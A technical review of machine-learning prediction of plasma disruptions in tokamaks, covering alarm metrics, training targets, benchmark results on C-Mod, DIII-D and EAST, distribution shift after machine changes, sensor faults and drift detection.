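An alarm threshold chosen on the test discharges fits the chance features of those discharges. Koshizuka and Yaguchi avoided this by splitting their data into four parts: 60% to train the models, 10% to set the threshold, 10% to choose between versions of each model, and 20% for the final test.

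Choosing a design after seeing the test results is the same mistake in another form. One of their extra experiments shows how tempting it can be. They measured alarms by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

On EAST, the main network scored 0.781, and removing the part that processes the most recent measurements raised the score to 0.941. Reporting only the EAST result would have made this change look like an improvement, but on DIII-D it cut the score from 0.384 to 0.066.

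### Score whole discharges

The discharge is the right unit for counting errors because one false alarm is enough to stop a healthy plasma. A five-second discharge contains 1,000 slices of 5 milliseconds. If a predictor wrongly flags only 0.1% of slices and its errors are independent, 63% of healthy discharges will contain at least one false alarm. Real errors cluster, which lowers that figure, but the slice error rate alone is not enough to calculate by how much.

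Scoring each discharge only once, near its end, also overstates a model's performance. In the published test of one convolutional network (a type of neural network that detects local patterns), each recording was cut off 40 milliseconds before its end and given a single risk score. An earlier spike in risk during a healthy discharge didn't count as a false alarm, although it would have stopped the plasma in live use. The network's published AUC on C-Mod was about 0.97. Koshizuka and Yaguchi rebuilt it, scored every healthy discharge by its highest risk at any time, and got 0.72. They also changed how it was trained, so the scoring accounts for only part of that gap.

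Very early alarms are harder to judge. Koshizuka and Yaguchi and the JET researchers both count an alarm as correct however early it comes, provided the discharge later disrupts. A spurious alarm in the first second can therefore count as a correct prediction of a disruption that happens much later from an unrelated cause. On the 668 new EAST discharges, the average warning time of Chen and colleagues' time-series model rose from 755 to 1,716 milliseconds, while its false alarms more than doubled. The warning time probably rose because the model raised alarms too readily, rather than because it predicted disruptions better.

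### What should the model learn to estimate?

Researchers must also choose what number the model should predict. Let t be the present moment, T the time of the disruption, and R = T − t the time remaining. Researchers commonly use three training targets.

**Disruptive or not.** The model learns a label d, which is the same at every moment of a discharge:

d(t) = 1 if the discharge disrupts, 0 if it does not

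Labeling every moment of a disruptive discharge as positive is simple, but it marks the first second as disruptive even if the plasma was healthy at the time. In Koshizuka and Yaguchi's tests, the network trained this way gave a median warning of more than a second on DIII-D and EAST, but its risk score often rose just as early in healthy discharges. Many researchers therefore label as positive only a fixed period before the disruption, called the class time.

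Estimating the time to disruption from the model's output still requires added assumptions. MIT's *Risk-Aware Framework Development for Disruption Prediction* explains the usual conversion, which assumes that the disruption is equally likely at any point in the class time C. Real disruptions are seldom distributed so evenly, but under that assumption, if the model gives a probability P, the chance of a disruption in the next Δt is P·Δt/C. With a class time of 400 milliseconds and an output of 0.8, the chance in the next 40 milliseconds would be 8%.

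**Time to disruption.** Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed to study how long patients live, estimates a whole distribution of remaining times. Let f(τ) be the probability density of a disruption after a further time τ, and S(τ) the probability that the plasma lasts longer than τ. Training minimises this sum over all moments in all discharges:

loss = −Σ log f(R) for disruptive discharges − Σ log S(R) for healthy ones

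For a healthy discharge, R is the time until it ended normally, and the model uses it only as evidence that the plasma survived at least that long. The risk within any chosen time H is 1 − S(H), so one model can support both fast and slow responses.

**Disruption within a fixed horizon.** The model learns only whether a disruption will occur within a chosen time H:

y(t) = 1 if 0 < R ≤ H, otherwise 0

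This matches the decision that the alarm has to make. The label jumps from 0 to 1 at a single instant, though, and the plasma does not. Koshizuka and Yaguchi therefore also tried a smoothed label that falls gradually from 1 to 0 between two times, a and b:

y(R) = (e^(−γ(R − a)) − e^(−γ(b − a))) / (1 − e^(−γ(b − a))) for a < R < b

On DIII-D, the parameters were a = 40 milliseconds, b = 120 milliseconds and γ = 0.025 per millisecond. The label is 1 in the last 40 milliseconds, 0.54 with 60 milliseconds left, 0.27 with 80 left, and 0 with 120 or more left.

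Survival models have shown some promise. *An application of survival analysis to disruption prediction via Random Forests* (2019) describes a discharge in which the survival approach could have avoided a false alarm from a plain threshold. Keith and colleagues later compared several survival models with ordinary classifiers on C-Mod and DIII-D. According to MIT's *Disruption Research publication in Journal of Fusion Energy*, the survival models gave longer warnings at a similar AUC and estimated the time to disruption more accurately.

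Koshizuka and Yaguchi found the opposite ranking at a 40-millisecond deadline, where the best fixed-horizon model beat both survival models that Keith and colleagues had used, on all three tokamaks. But at 300 milliseconds, one of those survival models scored an AUPRC of 0.50 on DIII-D and 0.77 on EAST, while the smoothed fixed-horizon model scored 0.32 and 0.40. The fixed-horizon model had not learned to predict disruptions more than 120 milliseconds away on DIII-D, or 240 on EAST. A fixed horizon therefore suits mitigation, while survival analysis remains a reasonable choice for avoidance.

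### A strict test on three tokamaks

Koshizuka and Yaguchi took their recordings from DisruptionBench, a public benchmark that Spangher, Bonotto and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DisruptionBench and Complimentary New Models*. The benchmark covers C-Mod, DIII-D and EAST, and its nine tasks differ in how much data from the target machine a model may train on. Koshizuka and Yaguchi trained and tested on each machine separately, which is the easiest case, using 4,504 discharges from C-Mod, 7,800 from DIII-D and 11,382 from EAST. The inputs were nine general plasma quantities, such as density, elongation and the error in the plasma current, and the neural networks for DIII-D and EAST used three more signals.

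They compared seven methods at a deadline of 40 milliseconds. They gave each method a threshold that should raise an alarm in about 1% of healthy discharges, and trained it three times from different random starting points (seeds). The table gives the method with the best average F1 on each machine.

| Tokamak | Best method | AUPRC | Disruptions caught in time | Alarm precision | Alarm F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
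| C-Mod | Random forest, fixed horizon | 0.722 | 29% | 32% | 0.308 |
| DIII-D | Neural network, smoothed horizon | 0.819 | 41% | 37% | 0.384 |
| EAST | Neural network, smoothed horizon | 0.975 | 76% | 82% | 0.781 |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Even the best result is well short of the 95% recall that Spangher, Rea and Zhu's *Developing and Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for Disruption Prediction* gives as the minimum for commercial tokamaks.

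The precision is low partly because Koshizuka and Yaguchi count late and repeated alarms in disruptive discharges as false. Their published rates imply that only about a fifth of the random forest's false alarms on C-Mod came from healthy plasmas. If each discharge counts once and only alarms in healthy discharges count as false, the F1 on C-Mod rises from 0.308 to 0.435. Recall is still 29%, and missed disruptions are the ones that would damage a machine.

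C-Mod may be difficult because its disruptions develop quickly. The random forest's AUPRC on C-Mod rises from 0.72 to 0.80 with a 10-millisecond deadline. Smoothing the labels raised F1 in every case, by 0.07 to 0.34 compared with the same network trained on abrupt labels.

### Why good ranking did not give dependable alarms

On DIII-D, the smoothed-horizon network had F1 scores of 0.098, 0.441 and 0.613 in three runs that differed only in their random seed. Its AUPRC varied much less, from 0.773 to 0.865.

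AUPRC depends on how well the model ranks all the discharges by risk, whereas an alarm depends on where one fixed threshold falls in that ranking. A 1% limit on false alarms puts the threshold among the few healthy discharges with the highest scores. Suppose 100 disruptive discharges score between 0.90 and 0.99. Of 664 healthy discharges, 654 score below 0.5 and ten briefly spike above 0.99. The AUC is 0.985 and the AUPRC is 0.76, both respectable. But if the laboratory allows only seven false alarms, the threshold must be above 0.99, and the predictor catches no disruptions.

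The real calibration set for DIII-D had 664 healthy discharges, so about seven alarms determined the threshold, compared with three or four on C-Mod. Koshizuka and Yaguchi counted every crossing of the threshold as a new alarm, so a single noisy discharge could use up the whole allowance of false alarms. When they redrew the calibration discharges at random 1,000 times without retraining the networks, the average F1 on DIII-D mostly ranged from 0.29 to 0.53. The thresholds also did not reliably keep false alarms within the limit. On the C-Mod test discharges, the random forest raised false alarms at more than three times the rate allowed in calibration.

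More calibration data would make the threshold steadier, and a better alarm policy might too. The models in this test raised an alarm as soon as the risk crossed the threshold once, whereas one of the JET predictors waits about 20 milliseconds on average to see whether the risk stays high. The inputs also left out temperature and density profiles, which measure how the plasma varies from core to edge. When Kates-Harbeck and colleagues added profiles, their neural network's AUC on DIII-D rose from 0.890 to 0.922. On the other hand, Koshizuka and Yaguchi split their discharges at random instead of by campaign, which probably made the test easier. They also tried 22 settings for the smoothed-horizon network and fewer for every other method, so its lead may be partly due to chance.

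AUC is a ranking score, and a predictor with a high AUC can still give poor alarms. The random forest in Koshizuka and Yaguchi's test had an AUC of 0.955 on EAST but caught only 22% of disruptions in time. Earlier headline results, such as the AUCs above 0.9 that Kates-Harbeck and colleagues reported in 2019 and the best DisruptionBench score of 0.97, therefore don't establish that those predictors give good alarms. MIT researchers make the related criticism that AUC partly reflects performance at false-alarm rates no laboratory would accept. A test report should therefore give recall at a fixed deadline and a fixed false-alarm rate, separately for each seed.

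### Learned predictors, simple thresholds and physics

A learned predictor is worth its complexity only if it outperforms a simple rule. The usual rule raises an alarm when the amplitude of a locked mode, a magnetic island that has stopped rotating, passes a preset level. This rule needs almost no training data, and an engineer can immediately see why it raised an alarm or failed to.

An alarm that relies on locked modes can come too late, because a locked mode may appear only tens of milliseconds before the disruption. Impurities build up more slowly. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues describe a JET discharge in which core radiation rose for about a second. Their network raised an alarm hundreds of milliseconds before the disruption, although nothing sudden happened near the end.

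However, learned models are still limited by the locked-mode signal. In the JET comparison, all but one of the missed disruptions involved a mode that locked late. The models used the mode's amplitude, which was too small or rose too slowly to set off an alarm. The comparison did not include a plain locked-mode threshold, so it does not show how many additional disruptions the learned models detected. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues also compared learned models only with each other, as did Koshizuka and Yaguchi. A fair test would run the threshold on the same discharges as the learned models, with the same deadline and the same limit on false alarms.

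DECAF (Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting), a physics-based system, searches the measurements for named events and tracks their order, such as an instability, then a loss of control over the plasma's boundary, then a vertical displacement. This gives the control system a cause to respond to. Physicists can check each link in the sequence separately, and they have some reason to expect the same physics on a new machine that has no disruption data.

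DECAF's developers have published tests on discharges from NSTX, a compact tokamak at Princeton. All of the discharges had a resistive wall mode, an instability of the whole plasma that can give very little warning. DECAF found the start of the mode and the loss of boundary and current control in every case, and a vertical displacement in 91%. A simplified physics model of the mode predicted instability in 84% of the unstable cases. Because the developers chose these discharges for that instability, the results cannot show how DECAF would perform on a normal mix of healthy and disruptive plasmas.

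Supporters of learned models reply that a trained model can detect combinations that nobody has described, whereas an event chain must be described in advance. Real-time systems also have to simplify the physics to keep up with the plasma. The two approaches overlap. Many learned predictors take physics quantities as inputs, such as the density relative to its known limit, and one of the JET models combines its learned risk with a separate check on the locked mode. The case for event chains is stronger for avoidance, which requires identifying a cause. For triggering mitigation, the better method is whichever has the higher recall at the permitted false-alarm rate.

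### Running live without acting

In shadow mode, a predictor receives live measurements and records its alarms, but no equipment responds to them. Running a predictor this way tests several things that can't be tested on archived data.

Researchers can drop incomplete recordings from an archive, but a live predictor has to cope with them. Koshizuka and Yaguchi removed 808 of 8,608 discharges from DIII-D and 2,965 of 14,347 (about a fifth) from EAST because a signal was missing throughout. A live predictor also has to cope with unannounced changes in the data. DIII-D's database switched the units of heating power between megawatts and kilowatts around discharge 156,000. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues did not correct for this, so their network received heating values close to zero for the earlier discharges. In shadow mode, staff would notice such a mistake before it could affect a plasma. The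 threshold is also fixed before the test discharges exist, so nobody can tune it to them.

The main advantage of shadow mode is that the plasma continues after an alarm, so staff can see whether the alarm was right. Once a mitigation system acts, that information is lost. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues report that mitigation ended many of JET's later discharges long before any disruption, and that nobody can know which would have disrupted. The JET comparison treats the opening of the gas valve as the time of the disruption. If the valve opened by mistake, a healthy discharge enters the test set as a disruptive one, and any new predictor that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Shadow mode has the same problem if an older protection system is still active.

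Shadow mode cannot show whether the response to a prediction works. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues argue that only live operation in which the predictor acts can determine its merits. Several laboratories have moved toward this. JET had a learned predictor running in real time by 2013, during its first campaigns with the metal wall. Rea (2020) reports that DIII-D had installed Kates-Harbeck and colleagues' network in its control system. The network produced a result in under 2 milliseconds, but staff were still studying how the actuators should respond. Random forests were already running live on DIII-D and EAST. The Korean tokamak KSTAR has since connected a live predictor to its mitigation system.

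These trials show that a model can run fast enough and trigger the right hardware. They are much weaker evidence about false alarms, because the response to each alarm changes the outcome that the alarm predicted. On a small machine that can survive disruptions, staff could avoid this problem by ignoring a random share of the alarms and recording whether disruptions follow. ITER could do this only in its early, low-current discharges.

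## What happens when the plant no longer resembles the training data?

Engineers test a disruption predictor on old recordings, then use it on a plant that has since changed. Staff replace sensors and wall tiles, and physicists raise the plasma current and heating power. The type of change determines how much the predictor's performance drops and how much new data engineers need to restore it.

### Three kinds of shift

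Let x stand for the measurements a predictor receives and y for the outcome, disruption or no disruption.

Sometimes the distribution of the measurements, P(x), changes while the plasma behaves as before. If a density gauge drifts and reads 10% too high, a predictor will place every plasma closer to the density limit than it is. A dead sensor that returns zero can do more harm, since zero may be a value that never occurred in training. The remedy is to restore the measurement. On Alcator C-Mod, the main coil for measuring the plasma current failed in the machine's last year of operation, and engineers calculated the current from other magnetic sensors instead. According to *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, this did not reduce the share of disruptions caught.

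Disruptions can also become more or less frequent, which changes P(y). On JET, about 20% of discharges in one scenario planned for ITER (the "hybrid") disrupted, compared with 80% in the baseline scenario, as *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques* reports. If frequency were the only difference between the two, staff could correct the predictor's probabilities without retraining it. They would convert each probability q to odds, q/(1 − q), and rescale:

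new odds = old odds × [p_new / (1 − p_new)] / [p_old / (1 − p_old)]

If the disruption rate rises from 20% in the training data to 80% in operation, the odds of disruption increase 16-fold, so a plasma that the model rates at 5% has a 46% chance of disrupting.

The hardest case is a change in P(y|x), the probability of a dangerous outcome given the measurements. A level of radiation that was harmless with one wall material or heating power may come before a disruption with another, or the reverse. Rescaling cannot fix this, because the relationship the model learned no longer holds. The model needs new examples, or a new measurement that separates dangerous cases from harmless ones.

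### A first reactor has no failures to learn from

Most disruption predictors are trained on past disruptions, but a large new machine needs protection before it has produced any. Dormido-Canto, Vega and colleagues (2013) write in *Development of an efficient real-time disruption predictor from scratch on JET* that ITER needs reliable predictors without waiting for hundreds of disruptions. ITER can collect some examples at low current, but its disruption budget allows almost none at high current.

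The problem recurs whenever the machine moves to a higher current. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting the extrapolation capability of disruption prediction to extended parameter regimes*, criticise earlier studies for assuming that a future machine will have little data but stable operating conditions. In practice, a new machine soon has plenty of data from gentle discharges, and then its operators move beyond those conditions.

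A new machine can readily supply data only from healthy discharges. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) trains a model on these discharges and adds examples of disruptions as they become available. However, a model trained only on normal operation may raise a false alarm when the machine enters a successful new operating regime, because that regime also differs from everything the machine has done before.

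### JET's new wall

JET faced something close to the first-reactor problem in 2011, when it began operating with a wall of beryllium and tungsten instead of carbon. *The influence of an ITER-like wall on disruptions at JET* reports that the disruption rate rose from 3.4% to 10%. Disrupting plasmas also radiated less of their energy, so more of it reached the wall by conduction.

JET's live disruption predictor, APODIS, was trained only on discharges with the carbon wall. It follows seven signals, including radiated power and locked-mode amplitude, over three successive 32-millisecond windows. In its first three campaigns with the metal wall, it caught 98.36% of disruptions, with an average warning of 426 milliseconds, and raised false alarms in 0.92% of healthy discharges, according to *Results of the JET real-time disruption predictor in the ITER-like wall campaigns* (Murari, 2013). From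 July 2013 to October 2014, still without retraining, it caught 85.38% of 390 disruptions, and its false alarm rate rose to 2.46%, according to *Disruption Prediction on JET During the ILW Experimental Campaigns* (Murari, 2016).

The share of missed disruptions therefore rose about ninefold, but not as soon as the wall changed. Perhaps the later experiments moved further from the conditions of the carbon years. The early detection rate of 98% may also be too high. The reported percentages are consistent with 2 misses among 122 disruptions, but Dormido-Canto and colleagues count 201 disruptions in the same three campaigns. If the 122 were the clearer cases, APODIS detected less than 98% of all disruptions even in those campaigns.

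Dormido-Canto and colleagues also tested how quickly a new predictor could learn to predict disruptions with the metal wall, using no carbon-wall data. They replayed the discharges in chronological order and tried several rules for when to retrain. Retraining after each missed disruption worked best. Those predictors caught 93.8% of disruptions with 2.8% false alarms, after training on at most 42 disruptions. That is a modest number for JET, but ITER could tolerate that many disruptions only at low current.

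A predictor can also regain accuracy without new training discharges. *CNN disruption predictor at JET* (Aymerich, Sias and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained on 155 discharges from 2011 to 2013. In 2020, high-power experiments produced bright radiation near the outer edge of the plasma. The network raised false alarms because its data came from a camera with a horizontal view, which could not show whether the radiation came from the edge or from impurities in the core. The team added a second camera with a vertical view and split the network into two parts. On the same test discharges, false alarms fell from 14 to 1 out of 149, and missed disruptions fell from 4 to 2 out of 108. Because the team made these changes after seeing the errors on those discharges, a later campaign would be a fairer test.

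The new wall also exposed a weakness in conventional protection. *Design, manufacture and initial operation of the beryllium components* (2013) describes a fault within 100 pulses of the first plasma. An emergency shutdown of a coil just after start-up left the plasma short of fuel, and a beam of fast electrons melted a small spot on the inner wall. With the carbon wall, no plasma would have survived such a start, so this part of the plant's response had never been tested. Engineers quickly corrected the fault. Hand-written rules, like learned ones, can contain a weakness for decades that appears only when conditions change.

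### Borrowing disruptions from other machines

A new tokamak could learn from the thousands of disruptions recorded on existing ones if disruptions look alike across machines. Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks*, tested this on C-Mod, DIII-D and EAST by treating each in turn as the new machine. Training their neural network on the other two machines alone was not enough. With all of EAST's own training data, including 2,301 disruptions, the network reached an AUC of 0.973 on EAST. It reached 0.959 with only 20 EAST disruptions, thousands of healthy EAST discharges and more than a thousand discharges from the other two machines.

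Data from disruptions on other machines improved the predictions, while data from healthy discharges on other machines made them worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that normal operation differs from one tokamak to another, but that plasmas close to a disruption behave similarly. For example, the voltage around the ring and the locked-mode signal rise on several machines shortly before a disruption. This similarity may also be why APODIS still worked with the new wall at first, since the locked-mode signal is one of its inputs.

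The result is encouraging for ITER, with two reservations. First, although the experiment used only twenty disruptions, it also used about 6,000 healthy EAST discharges. At one discharge every half hour, ITER would need some 3,000 hours of operation to collect as many. Second, the network needs every signal on a common scale. Zhu and colleagues subtracted the signal's average on each machine and divided by its standard deviation, but neither number is known for a machine that has not yet run. Using one scale for all three machines gave slightly worse results.

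In *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to make up for missing training data with simulations. They trained a model on data from EAST and tested it on J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese tokamak whose discharges last less than a second. A physics code simulated disruptions in J-TEXT's magnetic field, and a second program computed what J-TEXT's own X-ray detectors and magnetic coils would have measured. Each simulation gave 12 training samples, taken at 30-degree intervals around the ring.

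These synthetic signals were too clean, because they lacked the noise of real instruments. Liu and colleagues therefore split each signal into its frequencies. They kept the phases φ, which carry the timing of the instability, and replaced the strengths with the average strengths Ā from real EAST discharges:

adapted signal = F⁻¹[ Ā(f) · e^(iφ(f)) ]

where F⁻¹ turns the frequencies back into a signal over time. The table gives the results on 296 disruptive and 1,300 healthy J-TEXT discharges.

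| Training data | Disruptions caught | False alarms | Discharges classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAST only | 79% | 56% | 50% |
| EAST and raw synthetic signals | 92% | 73% | 39% |
| EAST and adapted synthetic signals | 69% | 45% | 57% |

The model classified 91% of test discharges correctly on EAST. Its accuracy was 41 percentage points lower on J-TEXT, and the adapted signals recovered 7 of those points. Even that gain is doubtful, because the gap between the share of disruptions caught and the false-alarm rate barely changed, from 23 points to 24. The model may simply have raised fewer alarms, which could improve accuracy because a predictor that never raised one would have classified 81% of these J-TEXT discharges correctly.

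The method also still needs some experimental data. Liu and colleagues describe a last step in which training matches the statistics of the synthetic data to those of experimental data from J-TEXT. A machine that has not run could not supply such data. They attribute the small gain to the resources simulation requires, which limited them to a modest number of cases. More varied simulations might help, since the simulated disruptions all came from injected impurities, and real ones have many other causes. For now, the 20 real disruptions in Zhu and colleagues' experiment look far more valuable than these simulations, although the two studies used different machines and scores.

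### A new tokamak that keeps changing

HL-3 in Chengdu, the largest tokamak operating in China, has been raising its current and pressure since its first plasma in 2020. *Implementing deep learning-based disruption prediction in a drifting data environment* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor trained on HL-3's first two campaigns. It achieved an AUC of 0.940 on a later campaign with 72 disruptive and 240 healthy discharges. Several additions to the model raised accuracy by up to 20%, including a learned placeholder for missing signals that keeps the model from treating a missing reading as zero.

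One addition is a "predict-first" network, in which one model forecasts how the plasma's current, shape and density will develop over the next 20 milliseconds, and a second estimates the disruption risk from the difference between this forecast and what happened. The idea is to treat an unexpected plasma response as suspicious at any current, because a high current may be safe on one day and dangerous on another.

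The team tested extrapolation on 3,819 discharges. For plasma current, they trained on discharges below 520,000 amperes and tested on three higher ranges, up to 1.7 million. They did the same for four other quantities, including the magnetic field and the stored energy. An ordinary network's AUC fell quickly outside its training range, and the predict-first network's fell more slowly.

Performance fell steadily as operators raised the current or magnetic field. When they raised stored energy or normalised pressure, it held up for a while and then dropped sharply, possibly because the plasma had switched to a different mode of confinement. The sharp drop is more dangerous in practice because it gives operators less warning than a steady decline. After several good results in a row at rising pressure, they would have reason to think the next step was safe too, when it might be the one where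 performance drops.

The forecasting model also gets worse in new conditions, but Yang and colleagues report that one or two discharges from the new range are enough to retune it. These can be healthy discharges, because forecasting needs no examples of disruptions. This is the least new data required in any of these studies, though operators still have to run the first discharge at each new level before the model is retuned for it.

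HL-3's operators then connected the predictor to the machine. In a high-pressure campaign, it triggered a gas injection system and gave the correct output in 21 of 22 valid discharges. With so few discharges, the true rate could be anywhere from about 77% to nearly 100%. In an earlier campaign, the operators raised the current to 1.6 million amperes while using a model trained at up to 1.15 million, and an alarm started a quick ramp-down instead of a gas injection. In one discharge, the predictor started the ramp-down after impurities accumulated, and the plasma disrupted at 0.9 million amperes. The team estimates that without the ramp-down it would have disrupted at about 1.4 million.

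### Missing, broken and falsified measurements

Sensors tend to fail when they are most needed, because the heat and electrical interference of a developing disruption can disable them. In *TOKAMARK*, Rousseau, Jackson and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark based on 11,573 discharges from MAST, a compact British tokamak that ran until 2013. They warn that learned models may fail silently outside their training data. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* uses data from the same discharges to measure how diagnostic models perform when signals disappear.

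Gaps in real data follow patterns. In a sample of 300 discharges, the plasma current measurement was never missing, while measurements of density and of light from the plasma's edge lacked about 15% of their data on average. Those two always went missing together because they shared an electronic trigger. An engineer who assumed that they failed independently would badly underestimate the chance of losing both.

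The benchmark trained four models on 200 discharges to forecast the plasma current 100 milliseconds ahead, then corrupted the inputs. When half of all values were missing at random, the error of a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in sequence, rose by 57%. Filling each gap with the last valid reading removed nearly all of that increase without retraining. Losing the most recent readings more than tripled the recurrent network's error, but raised the error of a model built from decision trees, which works with summary statistics, by at most 37%.

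An alarm based on the recurrent network's forecast caught 52% of disruptions with intact data and none when the last quarter of each window was missing. Filling the gap with each signal's average value from training raised the detection rate to 100%, which the benchmark presents as a recovery. However, a model should not do better with a quarter of its data missing than with all of it, so the filled-in values probably set off the alarm by themselves. All 50 test discharges disrupted, so an alarm that always sounds would also have scored 100%, and the test could not measure false alarms.

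A more ambitious remedy is to reconstruct the missing signals from the others. *FusionMAE* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 88 signals from HL-3, hiding a random quarter of them at each step. The model's reconstructions of hidden signals had an average correlation of 96.7% with the real ones. As more inputs were hidden, up to 20%, a disruption predictor that used the model lost accuracy much more slowly than an ordinary one. But a safety argument cannot count a reconstruction as an independent measurement, because it is inferred from the remaining sensors. The inference also relies on the usual relationships between signals, which may break down in an unusual plasma.

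Falsified data is harder to deal with than a broken sensor, because an attacker can choose values that look normal. Someone with access to the measurement network could, in principle, hide a developing fault or make a healthy plant shut down. Random-failure tests are a poor measure of this risk, because they sample ordinary faults rather than the worst combination an attacker could choose. The main defences are to restrict and authenticate access to the data, to check signals against each other and against physical laws, and to give the protection system its own sensors on a separate network. Cross-checks help only if the attacker cannot alter all the signals being compared.

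### When the system changes its own data

A controller can itself move the plant away from its training data. Suppose operators have always reduced the heating when radiation rose. The records then contain hardly any plasmas with both strong radiation and full heating, and no disruptions under those conditions. A controller optimizing for better performance may choose that combination because nothing in its training data shows that it is dangerous.

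Searching for the best option adds to the problem because the search favors options whose risk the model underestimates. For example, ten possible settings might each have a true disruption risk of 5%, while the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the controller picks the setting with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 2%, although the true risk is still 5%. Controllers trained in a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors in the same way.

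A disruption predictor that works well makes its own records less reliable, because once it stops a discharge, no one can observe whether that discharge would have disrupted. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 discharges would disrupt if left alone. The predictor raises an alarm in 90 of these and in 45 healthy ones, and each alarm starts a response that ends the discharge safely. Only the 10 missed disruptions happen. Staff then have to decide how to label the 135 discharges that the system stopped.

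| | What would have happened | Label stopped discharges "healthy" | Label stopped discharges "disruptive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptions | 100 | 10 | 145 |
| Disruptions caught | 90 | 0 | 135 |
| False alarms | 45 | 135 | 0 |
| Recall | 90% | 0% | 93% |
| Precision | 67% | 0% | 100% |

The "healthy" label makes a good predictor look useless, and retraining on these records would do more harm than that misjudgment. Suppose 82 of the 100 dangerous discharges had the same warning sign, and the predictor caught 80 of them. The records would show 2 disruptions in 82 discharges, so a new model would learn that the sign carries a risk of about 2%. It would stop raising alarms for that sign, and the disruptions would return. With the "disruptive" label, every false alarm counts as a correct prediction, and retraining makes the same false alarms more likely.

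Laboratories have to make this choice now. On HL-3, Yang and colleagues cut the last 200 milliseconds from discharges in which the mitigation system fired and treated the rest of each one as healthy. This avoids labelling an obvious warning sign as safe, but it discards the disruptions the predictor detected best. They call the use of such discharges an open question. The JET comparison of predictors instead counted the opening of the gas valve as the disruption.

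The most direct remedy is again to ignore a random share of the alarms at low current. If staff ignored 15 of the 135 alarms and 10 of those plasmas disrupted, they would estimate a precision of 67%, with an uncertainty range of about 38% to 88%. Narrowing that range to 10 points either way would require ignoring about 85 alarms and accepting about 57 real disruptions. Even then, the estimate may not hold at high current, where precision matters most.

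Easier remedies recover less of the lost information. Staff can label the stopped discharges "outcome unknown", and survival models can treat them like discharges that ended normally. However, the standard method assumes that the stopped discharges were no more dangerous than the ones that continued, whereas an alarm stops the ones that looked dangerous. Staff can also keep an archive of disruptions from before the predictor was connected and test every new version on it, although the archive becomes less representative as the machine changes.

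A gentler response to an alarm preserves more evidence of whether the alarm was correct. In the HL-3 discharge with the ramp-down, the plasma still disrupted, at a lower current. That is some evidence that the alarm was correct, which an immediate gas injection could not have provided. It is not conclusive, because a fast ramp-down can itself destabilise a plasma.

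## How can a running system tell that it is outside what it has learned?

Missed disruptions can show that a predictor no longer fits the plant, but each miss is expensive on a large tokamak. Monitoring software can warn staff earlier. It checks whether the measurements are sound, whether the sensors agree, whether the plasma resembles the training data, how uncertain the model is, and how often the model has recently been wrong. The sensor checks take microseconds but reveal little about whether the model is right. The record of recent errors measures the model's accuracy directly, but it can take years to build up.

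### Checking the sensors

The control system can reject a reading that is outside the instrument's range, too old, or suspiciously constant. Some inputs are calculated from other readings. For example, software finds the plasma's shape by adjusting a model of the magnetic field until it matches the sensor readings. If the fit does not converge in the time allowed, the software should flag the result as invalid.

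A wrong sensor reading can look plausible. Rajput, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science*, trained a model to predict how far DIII-D's main magnet coils bend under load. The sensors that measure the bending sometimes stick and return noise close to zero, as they would for an unloaded coil. The team removed the affected discharges before training. A live system would have to detect that the reported bending stayed near zero while current was flowing in the coils.

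Redundant sensors make such faults easier to find. If two density gauges disagree by more than their normal random error, one of them is probably wrong, and a third can show which. Small faults are harder to detect. If each gauge has a random error of 2%, their difference typically varies by 2.8%, and an alarm set at three times that would usually miss a 5% drift in one gauge.

A cumulative-sum test can detect such a drift by adding up small deviations. Let d be the difference between the gauges after each discharge, divided by its normal spread. The test keeps a running total C:

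C_new = max(0, C_old + d − k)

It raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. Engineers usually set the allowance k to half the drift they want to detect. With no drift, d averages zero, so the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. If one gauge drifts by one normal spread, the total grows by about 0.5 per discharge. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the test detects this drift after about 10 discharges on average and raises a false alarm about once in 930 discharges. An alarm on single differences above 3 has a similar false-alarm rate, one in 740, but takes about 44 discharges to detect the same drift. These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors. The test fails if both gauges drift together, for example because they share a power supply.

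### Measuring how unfamiliar a plasma is

Sound measurements can still describe a plasma unlike any in the training data. A simple way to detect this is to measure the distance from the average training example, taking into account how the inputs normally vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current measurements, μ is their average in training, and Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. Suppose heating power and stored heat have a correlation of 0.9. A plasma with both values 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of 1.5. If heating power is 1.5 standard deviations above average and stored heat is 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, although each value is ordinary on its own. The formula works best when the training data form a single cluster, which is rarely true of data from a tokamak with several operating scenarios.

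An autoencoder can handle more complicated patterns. It is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. It is trained on familiar data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar plasma. *Cross-Tokamak Deployment Study of Plasma Disruption Predictors Based on Convolutional Autoencoder* (2023) uses this error to predict disruptions.

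*Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* describes how the same group later moved this predictor from J-TEXT to EAST. In one EAST discharge, before any training on EAST data, the average error was 1.6 while the plasma was healthy and 33 shortly before the disruption. After training on 200 EAST discharges, the errors were 0.07 and 9.4. The ratio between them had grown from about 20 to nearly 140, but an alarm threshold of 10, which would have worked at first, would now have been above the average error before the disruption. Each retraining can therefore make the old threshold useless.

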